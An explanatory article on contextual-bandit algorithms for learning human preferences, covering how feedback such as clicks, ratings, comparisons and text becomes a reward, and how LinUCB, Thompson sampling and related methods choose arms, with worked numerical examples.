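# Contextual-bandit algorithms for learning human preferences

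## The contextual bandit problem

A contextual bandit is a machine learning problem in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options, using some information about each situation and getting feedback only on the option it chose. Algorithms that solve the problem are also called contextual bandits, and websites use them to pick news stories and advertisements for visitors. The information available before the choice is the *context*, each option is an *arm*, and the number representing the person's response is the *reward*. The vocabulary comes from gambling, where a slot machine is called a "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing a row of machines that look alike but pay differently has to find the best one while putting money into the others.

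Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) dates the study of bandits without context to a 1933 paper by Thompson. One early motive was medical trials, where doctors must treat current patients while learning which treatment works. Versions with context developed under several names, including associative bandits, associative reinforcement learning, bandits with covariates and bandits with side information. The present name took hold through two papers with authors at Yahoo. In *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*, Langford and Zhang (2007) studied how to match advertisements to web pages. The name was still unsettled, since the conference proceedings list the same paper as *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Multi-armed Bandits with Side Information*. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues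 (2010) adopted the term "contextual bandit" for the problem of choosing stories for Yahoo's front page. They also introduced LinUCB, an algorithm that fits a linear model of reward and adds a bonus for uncertainty.

### One round on a news page

Slivkins works with a simplified site, SimpleNews, modelled on a real product. It shows each visitor one headline about politics, sports, tech or arts. Each visit is one round, and each round has four steps.

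1. The algorithm observes the context $x_t$, here the visitor's gender and location and the time of day, written as a list of numbers.
2. It chooses an arm $a_t$, one of the four topics, and the page shows the top headline for that topic.
3. It observes the reward $r_t$, which is 1 if the visitor clicks within 20 seconds and 0 otherwise.
4. It adds the triple $(x_t, a_t, r_t)$ to its data and updates its rule for choosing.

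The third step makes the problem hard. A visitor who ignores the politics headline might have clicked on sports, but the site has no record of that. In Langford and Zhang's definition, each round has a context and a reward for every arm, but the algorithm observes only the reward for the arm it chooses.

In the Yahoo version, the context has a separate list of numbers for each arm, $x_{t,a}$, which describes the reader and the article together. This helps because editors add and remove articles all the time, and many readers are new to the site. If an article has features of its own, the algorithm can apply to it what it has learned from clicks on similar articles.

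### Policy and regret

A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that chooses an arm in each context. It might score every arm and pick the one with the highest score, or it might be a decision tree that branches on the visitor's location, then the hour, and so on down to a topic. Comparing policies requires the expected reward of arm $a$ in context $x$, written $\mu(a \mid x)$. When the reward is a click, it is the probability of a click. The best policy, $\pi^*$, picks the arm with the highest $\mu(a \mid x)$ in every context.

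Li and colleagues remark that a teenage boy is much more likely to care about an article on iPods than one on retirement plans. Suppose, with invented figures, that the click probabilities are these:

| | Story on a music player | Story on pensions |
|---|---|---|
| Teenage reader | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Older reader | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The best policy shows the music player to teenagers and pensions to older readers. If the two groups are equally large, it averages 0.07 clicks per visit.

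*Regret* is the total expected reward that an algorithm loses over $T$ rounds by not having chosen the best arm every time:

$$R(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \mu(\pi^*(x_t) \mid x_t) - \mu(a_t \mid x_t) \Big)\right]$$

Each time the page offers an older reader the music player, regret grows by 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04, whether or not the reader clicks. Regret can't be measured on a live site, because it depends on the probabilities that the algorithm is trying to learn. Researchers use it in proofs and simulations, where its growth rate matters most. If regret grows in proportion to $T$ (linear regret), the algorithm keeps making mistakes at a steady rate. If it grows more slowly (sublinear regret), the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

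Langford and Zhang use a weaker benchmark, the best policy in a set fixed in advance, such as all policies that score arms with a linear formula. An algorithm with low regret then does nearly as well as the best policy in that set, but it can still perform poorly if no policy in the set fits the readers well.

### Exploration and exploitation

*Exploitation* is choosing the arm that currently looks best. An algorithm that only exploits is called greedy, and it can settle permanently on the wrong arm.

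For the older readers in the table, the algorithm shows each story once, keeps a click average for each, and then always shows the story with the higher average, tossing a coin when the averages are equal. If the first older reader passes over the pensions story and the second clicks on the music player, the averages are 0 and 1. The music player's average will drop towards its true value of 0.02, but it can never reach 0 because it includes that one click. The algorithm therefore never shows the pensions story to an older reader again, and that story's average stays at 0. After a thousand readers, the algorithm is still comparing roughly 0.02 with 0, even though the true value for the pensions story is 0.06.

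That start has a probability of about 2 per cent. Because click rates are so low, both stories will usually begin with no click. The algorithm then chooses between them by coin toss until one gets a click, which takes another 25 readers on average, and shows that story from then on. The music player gets the first click with probability 0.02/(0.02 + 0.06), or one in four. Across both kinds of start, the algorithm settles permanently on the worse story in about a quarter of runs. Each of those runs loses 40,000 clicks per million older readers. The average loss over all runs is about 10,000 clicks per million, and this rate never falls, so regret is linear.

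Greedy choice can also fail in problems that don't involve click averages. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out when it fails for problems with a finite set of possible reward functions. Failure depends on whether there is a *decoy*, a false reward function that is correct about one inferior arm but makes that arm look best. Once the algorithm adopts a decoy, it keeps choosing that arm, and the rewards it sees match what the decoy predicts. They proved that if a decoy exists, a greedy algorithm that starts with one sample of each arm has a positive, though possibly very small, probability of getting stuck on it forever. Almost any sensible algorithm succeeds when there is no decoy.

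Slivkins and colleagues found that greedy choice can succeed or fail in contextual bandits. It works when rewards are linear in the context and the contexts are diverse enough. This is probably because, when readers differ widely, the arm with the highest estimated reward changes from one visit to the next, so the algorithm collects data on many arms without deliberately exploring.

The usual remedy is *exploration*, which means choosing an arm to learn about it. In the example, showing the pensions story occasionally would be enough to correct the error. But exploration risks giving one visitor a worse story for the benefit of later visitors, and Slivkins and colleagues point out that some may consider this unfair.

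How much exploration is worthwhile depends on how long the algorithm will run. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, kept the greedy rule but credited every arm with some imaginary clicks and showings at the start. If each story in the example gets one of each, the pensions story scores (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5 after its first failure instead of 0. The music player starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 after two readers in a row ignore it, which ties it with pensions. In their simulations, which had no contexts, such rules matched or beat leading exploring algorithms over a fixed number of rounds. An exploring algorithm keeps losing clicks to its trials, while a greedy one loses many clicks only in the runs where it gets stuck on a worse arm. The greedy algorithm's average loss can therefore be smaller over a short run, but it grows linearly and eventually exceeds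 the exploring algorithm's. News stories go stale quickly, so a news page may be closer to the short case than most of the theory assumes.

### Three neighbouring problems

Without the context, the problem is the ordinary multi-armed bandit, in which the algorithm looks for the single arm that is best on average. With the invented figures, that arm is the music player, which gets 0.05 clicks per visit. The best policy gets 0.07, and more data would not close the gap. One could run a separate ordinary bandit for each kind of reader, as the greedy example in effect did, but Slivkins shows that the upper bound on regret then grows with the square root of the number of contexts. This is manageable with two kinds of reader, but twenty yes-or-no features make more than a million contexts, most of which will rarely occur twice. Contextual-bandit algorithms therefore have to generalise from one context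 to similar ones.

In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer. Langford (2018) points out in tutorial slides that an image of a handwritten digit has a correct label, while nobody can supply the correct news story for a given reader. Choosing stories for a news page would be a supervised problem if the site could see, for every visitor, which of all the stories that visitor would have clicked. Any proposed policy could then be checked against the full record. Without those answers, a learner needs more data, but the increase is bounded. *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees* (2010) gives it as a factor of $K$, the number of arms, so SimpleNews, with its four topics, would need about four times as many visits for the same accuracy. Another difference, particularly important for learning preferences, is that a bandit algorithm produces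 its own data by what it shows, whereas a supervised learner usually receives its data from elsewhere.

In reinforcement learning, an action also affects later situations. A robot that moves a cup changes the table it faces next, and a good first move may bring no reward until the third. A contextual bandit assumes that the last choice does not affect the next context. Langford and Zhang describe reinforcement learning with a horizon of a single step as "essentially the same setting". This assumption is easy to accept when every round brings a new visitor. It is much stronger when the same reader returns each morning, because yesterday's stories may affect what that reader wants today. The algorithm can account for this only if the context includes a record of those stories.

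### What "learning a preference" means here

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) describes preference learning as finding a model that predicts people's preferences from their observed behaviour. The methods it lists include using contextual bandits, fitting a utility function to revealed preferences (the choices people have made), and specifying a model of human behaviour in advance and then fitting its parameters. It notes that these methods usually assume that preferences stay fixed and that people act on them except for random mistakes.

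For a contextual bandit, learning a preference means estimating the function $\mu(a \mid x)$ from context and arm to expected reward. "Older readers prefer the pensions story" means only that an expected reward of 0.06 is larger than one of 0.02. The estimate is an average over everyone with the same $x$, so SimpleNews treats two readers who share a gender, a location and an hour of the day as having identical preferences, however different their tastes.

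A preference in this sense includes distances as well as an order, and regret depends on the distances, so confusing two stories with expected rewards of 0.060 and 0.059 adds little regret. However, expected rewards cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives the example of three groups of voters and three pizza toppings. One group ranks pepperoni over mushroom over Hawaiian, the second ranks mushroom over Hawaiian over pepperoni, and the third ranks Hawaiian over pepperoni over mushroom. If the groups are equal in size, two thirds of the voters prefer pepperoni to mushroom, two thirds prefer mushroom to Hawaiian, and two thirds prefer Hawaiian to pepperoni. Three expected rewards cannot reproduce this cycle, because numbers always have an order. If the context identified the group, expected rewards could represent the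 preferences, because each group's ranking is consistent.

Clicks are even further from a reader's considered judgement. A reader may click on every story about celebrity divorces and say, if asked, that the page carries far too many of them. An algorithm rewarded for clicks will estimate that reader's $\mu(a \mid x)$ correctly and keep showing those stories. Slivkins calls the reward a convenient proxy for a long-term objective such as customer satisfaction, and recommends that sites log everything they can observe about the outcome, including reading time, so that they can replace the proxy when they find a better one.

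## Turning human feedback into a reward

A contextual bandit needs a numerical reward for every user response, but people rarely respond in numbers. They click, close the page, give four stars, correct a mistake or write a complaint. The system's designers must decide what reward to assign to each of these, and the algorithm maximises that reward even if they chose badly. The survey *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) separates ratings, which state a preference explicitly, from the other traces people leave on a platform, which are abundant but give only indirect evidence.

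### Clicks, viewing time and stars

SimpleNews scores a click as 1 and no click as 0. Clicks take the reader almost no effort and are available immediately, but the reader clicks before reading, so the reward mostly measures the appeal of the headline. Viewing time captures more of the experience, but it depends on the length of the item. If someone watches 90 seconds of a two-minute clip and three minutes of a twenty-minute film, the film gets a higher reward in seconds, while the clip gets a higher reward as a fraction watched (0.75 against 0.15). Neither measure distinguishes an attentive viewer from one who has left the room.

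Likert scales (on which people mark how far they agree with a statement) and star ratings come closer to a judgement. Using the points directly as a reward assumes that the steps are equal, so that a 1 and a 5 add up to the same reward as two 3s. The designer also needs a rule for people who give no rating, and the choice of rule can determine which arm wins.

In another example with invented figures, a page can show a story about a celebrity divorce or one about pensions, and everyone who clicks on a story also rates it.

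| | Divorce story | Pensions story |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Average rating after a click | 2 stars | 4.5 stars |
| Expected reward: 1 for a click | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Expected reward: number of stars, 0 for no click | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Expected reward: stars minus 3, 0 for no click | −0.10 | 0.06 |

An algorithm that maximises clicks picks the divorce story, while one that maximises the average rating picks the pensions story. If the reward is the number of stars, with 0 for no click, the algorithm still picks the divorce story, because a reader who clicks and leaves one star adds more reward than a reader who scrolls past. Subtracting the midpoint of the scale from each rating makes low ratings negative, and the algorithm then picks the pensions story from the same ratings.

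Some recommenders discard the rating. *A Technique to Model Product Information and User Reviews (MPIUR)* (2026) treats every recorded interaction as a positive example, so a purchase rated one star counts as much as one rated five.

### What distorts clicks and ratings

People respond only to what the page shows them, so if a site has never offered a reader an opera review, the lack of opera clicks isn't evidence that the reader dislikes opera. A bandit treats the response to an unshown arm as missing, but designers who train a recommender on old logs often record it as zero. *MPIUR* ranks each item a person chose against 99 sampled items that count as negatives, some of which the person may never have seen. Even when the log records every item shown, a reader who saw one opera review and three hundred football reports has revealed far more about their interest in football than in opera.

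A story's position on the page also affects how many clicks it gets. A common model assumes that a reader first looks at a slot, then clicks if the story appeals. Suppose 80 per cent of visitors look at the top slot and 20 per cent look at the fourth. A story that appeals to 5 per cent of those who see it gets clicks from 4 per cent of visitors in the top slot, while a story that appeals to 10 per cent gets clicks from only 2 per cent in the fourth. An algorithm that counts raw clicks ranks the weaker story higher and keeps it at the top, where it collects still more clicks. Dividing each click rate by the share of visitors who look at the slot recovers the 5 and 10 per cent. The site has to estimate those shares, for instance by swapping stories between slots at random. SimpleNews doesn't have this problem because it shows only one headline.

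Ratings are hard to compare because people use the scale differently. Data Skeptic's podcast episode *Book Ratings and Recommendations* presents research by Hannes Rosenbusch that splits the variation in Goodreads stars into a part due to the book and a part due to the reader. For many professionally published books, the differences between books were small compared with the differences between readers. A reader who gives everything one star less than others do still ranks the books in the same order. But if harsh raters happen to see mostly history books, a system that pools ratings will underrate history books for everyone. Subtracting each person's average helps, but it requires several ratings per person, and it wrongly raises the scores of someone who has so far seen only books they dislike.

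Finally, engagement can differ from what people want on reflection. A reader may click on every story about a celebrity divorce yet wish the page carried fewer of them. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) argues that engagement history misses such wishes, and proposes letting people type requests such as "I want content that helps me learn about other perspectives".

Asking people what they want solves only part of the problem. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 news readers had declared with the categories they clicked on. For 77 per cent of readers, the category they clicked most was among their declared interests, compared with 55 to 62 per cent when the researchers scrambled the data. But the two sets of categories overlapped little. The number of categories in both sets, divided by the number in either, averaged 0.23, where 1 would mean identical sets. The declarations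 usually captured a reader's main interest but missed most of the variety. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that people conveyed their preferences to an AI better through their choices than through written statements, and that as few as two observed choices could be as predictive as a statement. But predicting choices is a different goal from serving considered wishes, so this result doesn't address the divorce reader's complaint.

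In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that the usual justification for recommender systems gives them no coherent normative foundation. That justification is that the systems estimate people's preferences and make people better off by satisfying them.

### Ratings against comparisons

Asking people which of two options is better avoids differences in how they use rating scales, since a harsh rater and a generous one can give the same answer. Contextual dueling bandits learn from such answers alone. In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) worked out when comparisons should beat ratings in the offline case, where the learner has to find a good policy from a fixed set of human judgements.

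In their model, an arm with true reward $r$ receives the rating

$$\tilde r = h(r, \varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and the function $h$ combines the noise with the person's bias. Earlier models simply added a bias to each arm's reward, which could lift a bad arm above the best one and make the best arm impossible to find. Ji and colleagues require the average rating to rise with the true reward, so the bias distorts distances but keeps the order. In their main example, $h(r,\varepsilon) = r^2 + r^2\varepsilon|\varepsilon|$, and the average rating is $r^2$. Two arms worth 0.1 and 0.2 then get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, which shrinks the gap between them from 0.10 to 0.03. Large errors are also more common than under ordinary bell-curve noise.

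For comparisons they use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring arm $a$ to arm $b$ in context $x$ is

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}}.$$

The algorithm that learns from ratings averages each arm's ratings and, to be cautious, subtracts a penalty that is larger for arms with few ratings. It can still fail when the data cover the best policy's arms well and others thinly. A rarely rated arm can get a very high average by chance, and a penalty based only on the variance of the noise is too small to correct it. Ji and colleagues proved that with such a penalty, the expected loss in some problems never falls below a fixed level, however many ratings are collected.

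Covering all arms evenly removes that failure, but the bias still slows learning. With the squared bias, the worst-case loss falls no faster than $n^{-1/4}$ in the number of ratings $n$, whereas it falls roughly as $n^{-1/2}$ with unbiased comparisons and adequate coverage. Halving the loss takes at least sixteen times as many ratings, but only about four times as many comparisons.

That contest gives the ratings a bias and the comparisons none. Ji and colleagues therefore ran a second one, in which people also compare arms by their biased values. For a problem with one context and two arms, and simpler additive noise in the ratings, they proved that

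$$\frac{n_{\text{rate}}}{n_{\text{pref}}} < \frac{\sigma^2}{4},$$

where the two numbers are the ratings and the comparisons needed to find the better arm with a given confidence. Ratings need fewer samples whenever $\sigma^2$ is at most 4. Since average ratings lie between 0 and 1 here, a variance of 4 means a typical error twice as long as the whole scale, and few real raters can be that erratic. A comparison yields a single yes or no, and under the Bradley-Terry model it is a noisy one. Even when two arms are a full point apart, people pick the better one only 73 per cent of the time.

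Comparisons work better than ratings if people distort their ratings much more than their comparisons. Ji and colleagues think people probably do, because methods based on comparisons have done well in practice. Their model assumes how much people distort each kind of answer, so their theorems can't settle the question. Having the same people rate and compare the same arms would be a more direct test.

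### Corrections from an expert

An expert can name the arm that the algorithm should have chosen. This gives information about an arm the algorithm may never have tried, but not about how much better that arm is. Experts are also expensive, so the algorithm needs a rule for when to ask them.

Seraj, Meng and Sylvain (2025), in *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback*, base the rule on the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices:

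$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\log \pi(a \mid x).$$

If SimpleNews picks each of its four topics with equal probability, the entropy is 1.39. If it picks sports with probability 0.97 and each other topic with probability 0.01, the entropy is 0.17. With a threshold of 1, the algorithm consults the expert only in the first case. It can then use the answer in two ways. Under *action recommendation*, it takes an arm the expert recommends and collects its reward. Under *reward manipulation*, it keeps its own choice, but a penalty lowers the reward if the expert would not have recommended that arm.

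The test used three datasets in which each item has several correct labels, and choosing a correct one earned a reward of 1. A program simulated the human expert, giving correct advice with a set probability and bad advice otherwise. The entropy rule gave lower regret than two existing methods, one of which also used simulated human feedback, and it used the expert's advice on fewer than 30 per cent of training steps.

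More accurate experts sometimes increased regret. On the Delicious dataset, one learner's regret under reward manipulation rose from about 101 when the expert was right 20 per cent of the time to about 140 at 80 per cent. Seraj and colleagues attribute such results to exploration, since good advice keeps the algorithm on arms already known to work, while bad advice pushes it to try others. Their theoretical bound on regret, by contrast, falls as the expert improves, and the part that comes from consulting the expert reaches zero when the expert is perfect. The results do not contradict the bound, which only limits how large regret can get, but they make it a poor guide to deciding how accurate an expert should be.

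An entropy rule also misses confident mistakes. A greedy algorithm that always picks the music player for older readers has zero entropy, so the rule would never trigger a request for human feedback on the pensions story.

### Written feedback

A comment such as "good reporting, but I've had enough of this trial" contains a judgement of the story and a reason for wanting no more like it. Scoring the comment from 0 to 1, with a language model for instance, records only the judgement. Comments are also scarce. *Clicks or Comments?* (Murphy, 2025) notes that a detailed review conveys more than a yes-or-no review but takes more effort to give, so platforms receive fewer detailed reviews. A system that learns only from people who write will be biased towards frequent reviewers, a limitation *MPIUR* acknowledges in its own data.

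Text can be more useful as part of the context. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compared three records of people's preferences: a table of the items each person had interacted with, free-form written profiles, and a short list of features that a language model extracted from those profiles. The usual way to make predictions from the table is collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's tastes from those of people with similar histories. Predictors based on text did much better than collaborative filtering for people with little history and remained competitive as histories grew. The feature list kept most of the useful information in the text, and a bandit can use the list directly as context. Combining all three records worked best, so each must contain something the others lack.

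The advantage for newcomers fits earlier work. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) found that language models given written preferences could compete with standard methods when there were few ratings.

*Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (2025) found that reviews of particular items predicted ratings better than general descriptions of a person's taste. But language models wrote those descriptions by summarising the same reviews, so the descriptions could lose information but not add any. Descriptions that people write of their own taste might predict ratings better.

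Text can also supply a starting belief, which the system then updates from clicks. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) tested this with Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible preference model at random and picks the arm that is best under it. A language model set the initial beliefs about each comment's appeal, replacing a uniform prior. The gain in click rate was largest for comments already shown 10 to 49 times, and it faded with further showings. For comments with fewer than ten showings, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, so the system still had to explore.

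### Inferring the reward from reactions

In *interaction-grounded learning*, the algorithm receives a reaction $y$ instead of a reward, such as a gesture, a sentence or a pattern of scrolling, and must infer which reactions mean approval. Xie and colleagues introduced the problem in 2021, assuming that everyone who likes an arm reacts in the same way. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets reactions differ from person to person and gives the first algorithms for that case with a proven limit on regret.

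The hidden reward is 1 if the person likes the arm and 0 otherwise, and learning it requires three assumptions:

- Once the context and the hidden reward are fixed, the reaction does not depend on the arm. A given reader shows pleasure in the same way over sports and over politics.
- The learner's set of candidate models contains the true expected rewards, together with a rule that correctly translates each person's reactions into likes and dislikes.
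- Likes are sparse. In every context, the expected rewards of the $K$ arms add up to at most some number $\alpha$ below $K/2$, and the best arm's expected reward is at least $\theta$, where $\theta > \alpha/(K-\alpha)$.

The algorithm first chooses arms uniformly at random and trains a model to predict the chosen arm from the context and the reaction. Suppose a SimpleNews reader likes sports stories with probability 0.8 and stories on each of the other three topics with probability 0.1, for a total of 1.1. When this reader is pleased, the probability that the story was about sports is 0.8/1.1, or 73 per cent. When the reader is displeased, the probability is 7 per cent for sports and 31 per cent for each other topic. A reaction that makes the arm easy to predict is therefore a sign of approval, and the algorithm can count it as a reward of 1 if the probability of the chosen arm reaches $\theta/\alpha$,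 here 73 per cent.

This rule misses the times the reader enjoys a politics story, because politics remains an unlikely guess. Zhang and colleagues proved that the rule never overestimates rewards and is exact for the best arm, which is enough to identify the best policy.

With a sharp cut-off, a small error in an estimated probability can change the reward from 1 to 0, as an estimate of 72 per cent would here. Zhang and colleagues replaced the cut-off with a ramp. In this example, the reward rises from 0 at a probability of about 54 per cent to 1 at 73 per cent, so an estimate of 72 per cent still gives a reward of 0.96.

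These algorithms never see the reward, and their regret grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, whereas algorithms that do see it can achieve roughly $T^{1/2}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is a regret of 10,000 rather than 1,000. The experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with images as the feedback, and a set of conversations with text as the feedback. The algorithms learned effectively, and the ramp was important to their performance. A version that kept adjusting its choices after the random phase could do better in practice than one that fixed its policy at that point, although the two have similar guarantees.

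The assumption that likes are sparse is the one most likely to fail on a news page. Suppose a reader likes politics, sports and tech stories with probability 0.9 each and arts stories with probability 0.1. Displeasure then makes the topic easy to guess, because 75 per cent of this reader's displeased reactions are to arts stories. With the same cut-off, the algorithm would interpret the displeasure as approval and keep showing this reader arts stories.

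## How the algorithm estimates preferences and decides what to try

Once every response is a number, the algorithm estimates how much reward each arm would bring in the current context, then decides whether to act on the estimates or test them. LinUCB does both with a small amount of linear algebra. Some other methods change only how it chooses an arm, and others replace only its linear model.

### How LinUCB scores an arm

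Li and colleagues assume that expected reward is a weighted sum of the features in the context. For a context $x$ with $d$ features,

$$\mu(a \mid x) = x^\top \theta_a = x_1\theta_{a,1} + \dots + x_d\theta_{a,d}.$$

The algorithm has to estimate the weights $\theta_a$ from the rewards. In the basic version, which Li and colleagues call disjoint, each arm has its own weights and learns only from the rounds in which the page showed that arm. The algorithm summarises those rounds in a $d \times d$ matrix $A_a$ and a list of $d$ numbers $b_a$:

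$$A_a = I + \sum x x^\top, \qquad b_a = \sum r\,x.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. $A_a$ records the contexts in which the arm has appeared, and $b_a$ adds up the same contexts multiplied by the rewards. The estimated weights are

$$\hat\theta_a = A_a^{-1} b_a.$$

This is ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise the sum of the squared prediction errors plus the sum of the squared weights. The second sum comes from the identity matrix and keeps the weights near zero until there are enough data to move them.

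The algorithm also needs a measure of how uncertain each estimate is in the current context. LinUCB uses the *width*

$$w_a(x) = \sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x},$$

and gives each arm the score

$$x^\top\hat\theta_a + \alpha\, w_a(x).$$

The algorithm picks the arm with the highest score, observes the reward $r$, and adds $xx^\top$ to that arm's $A_a$ and $r\,x$ to its $b_a$. The number $\alpha$ sets how much uncertainty adds to the score. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound" because the score is meant to be the top of a range that probably contains the true expected reward. An arm can have the highest score because its estimated reward is high or because the algorithm has little data on it.

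The width shrinks only for contexts that resemble those in which the arm has already been shown. Suppose a page has shown a story $n$ times, always in the context $(1,0)$. The diagonal entries of $A_a$ are then $1+n$ and $1$. The width is $1/\sqrt{1+n}$ in the context $(1,0)$, but it is still 1 in the context $(0,1)$, however large $n$ is, because those showings involved only the first weight and give no information about the second. After 99 showings, the widths in these two contexts are 0.1 and 1, and the width in the mixed context $(0.6, 0.8)$ is 0.80.

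### Four rounds worked through

Suppose there are two arms, a pensions story (P) and a celebrity story (C). Two features measure how much a reader has read about money and about entertainment, in that order, and are scaled so that the feature vector has length 1. Both arms start with $A$ equal to the identity matrix and $b$ equal to zero, and $\alpha = 1$. The first three readers have read only about money.

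| Round | Context | Score of P (estimate + width) | Score of C (estimate + width) | Shown | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | P, after a tie | click |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.5 + 0.707 = 1.207 | 0 + 1 = 1 | P | no click |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 0.333 + 0.577 = 0.911 | 0 + 1 = 1 | C | no click |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.2 + 0.872 = 1.072 | 0 + 0.906 = 0.906 | P | |

After the click in round 1, the diagonal of $A_P$ changes from (1, 1) to (2, 1) and $b_P$ becomes (1, 0). Inverting a diagonal matrix means inverting its diagonal entries, so the estimated weights are (1/2, 0). P now scores $1/2 + \sqrt{1/2} \approx 1.207$ and C scores 1, so the page shows P again.

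In round 2 the reader doesn't click. The diagonal of $A_P$ becomes (3, 1), while $b_P$ stays the same because the reward was 0. The weights fall to (1/3, 0) and the score to $1/3 + \sqrt{1/3} = 0.911$. The estimate drops because the reader didn't click, and the width drops because the page has shown P once more. C still has its full bonus of 1, so the page shows C in round 3. That reader doesn't click either, and the diagonal of $A_C$ becomes (2, 1).

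The fourth reader reads mostly about entertainment. P's estimate is $0.6 \times 1/3 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.2$, and its width is $\sqrt{0.36/3 + 0.64} = 0.872$. C's estimate is 0, and its width is $\sqrt{0.36/2 + 0.64} = 0.906$. P has the higher score, although its lead comes entirely from how money readers responded. Most of each score now comes from uncertainty about the second feature, on which neither story has been tested yet. If this reader clicks, P's weights rise to about 0.42 and 0.36, and the algorithm gets its first evidence about entertainment readers.

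Two of P's scores exceed 1, which is impossible for a click probability. This is harmless because the algorithm uses the scores only to rank the arms.

### Sharing what it learns between arms

With disjoint weights, a new article starts from nothing, even if the page has already shown a hundred similar ones. The hybrid version of LinUCB adds a second set of features $z$, whose weights $\beta$ are common to all arms:

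$$\mu(a \mid x, z) = z^\top\beta + x^\top\theta_a.$$

On Yahoo's page, $z$ contained 36 numbers, each the product of one of six numbers describing the reader and one of six describing the article. A weight in $\beta$ can therefore represent a general tendency, such as how much a certain kind of reader likes a certain kind of article.

Suppose $z = 1$ whenever a money reader sees a money story, and each story has one feature of its own that always equals 1. When a money reader clicks on the pensions story, ridge regression splits the credit equally, so the shared weight and the story's own weight both become 1/3. If an editor then adds a story about mortgages, its estimate for money readers starts at 1/3 and its width at 1.29. Without that click, they would have started at 0 and 1.41. The algorithm fits each arm's own weights to the part of the reward that the shared weights leave unexplained,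 so later clicks can separate the appeal of money stories in general from that of the pensions story in particular.

### Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy

Ridge regression also has a Bayesian interpretation. Before seeing any data, we assume each weight is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. After seeing the data, our estimate of the weights is a bell curve centred on $\hat\theta_a$, with a spread given by $A_a^{-1}$. Under this interpretation, LinUCB's width is the standard deviation of the predicted reward.

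Thompson sampling makes its random draw from this second bell curve, with the spread scaled by a number $v$,

$$\tilde\theta_a \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta_a,\; v^2 A_a^{-1}),$$

and picks the arm with the highest $x^\top\tilde\theta_a$. An uncertain arm sometimes gets a lucky draw, and it gets fewer of them as the data accumulate. The number $v$ plays the same part as $\alpha$. In round 3 of the example, with $v = 1$, P's sampled score has mean 0.333 and standard deviation 0.577, while C's has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. C wins about 39 per cent of the time. With $v = 0.1$ it wins about 0.2 per cent of the time.

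*Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) gave the first regret guarantee for this method with contexts. The proof needs $v = R\sqrt{9d\ln(t/\delta)}$, where $R$ measures the noise in the rewards (1/2 is enough for clicks), $t$ is the round and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. The example has two weights for each of two stories, so $d = 4$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives $v \approx 6$ in round 3, so the algorithm is almost equally likely to choose either story.

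Epsilon-greedy does not use the width. It picks the arm with the highest estimate with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and otherwise picks an arm at random. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it shows C in round 3 with probability 5 per cent, so C's first trial would take 20 rounds on average. Unless the designer reduces $\varepsilon$ over time, the page still shows one reader in ten a random story after a million visits, including stories already known to be unpopular.

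Randomness helps on a busy site, where hundreds of readers may arrive before the system processes the latest clicks. Until it updates, LinUCB gives the same arm to every reader with the same context, while Thompson sampling spreads those readers over several plausible arms. Agrawal and Goyal cite earlier experiments in which Thompson sampling handled delayed feedback better than the other methods.

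### Models that are not linear

A weighted sum can't represent a reader who likes long articles at weekends and short ones on weekdays, unless someone adds a feature for that combination. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, showed how to turn almost any regression method into a contextual bandit. Their algorithm, SquareCB, asks the regression model $\hat f$ to predict the reward of each of the $K$ arms. It then converts the predictions into probabilities by *inverse-gap weighting*. If $\hat a$ is the arm with the highest prediction, every other arm gets probability

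$$p_a = \frac{1}{K + \gamma\,\big(\hat f(x,\hat a) - \hat f(x,a)\big)},$$

and $\hat a$ gets the rest. An arm's chance of a trial falls as its predicted gap to the best arm grows. Zhang and colleagues use the same formula in one of their algorithms for inferring rewards from reactions.

For SimpleNews, with invented predictions, the probabilities look like this:

| | Politics | Sports | Tech | Arts |
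|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a click | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Chance of being shown, $\gamma = 100$ | 60% | 17% | 14% | 9% |
| Chance of being shown, $\gamma = 1000$ | 92% | 4% | 3% | 1% |

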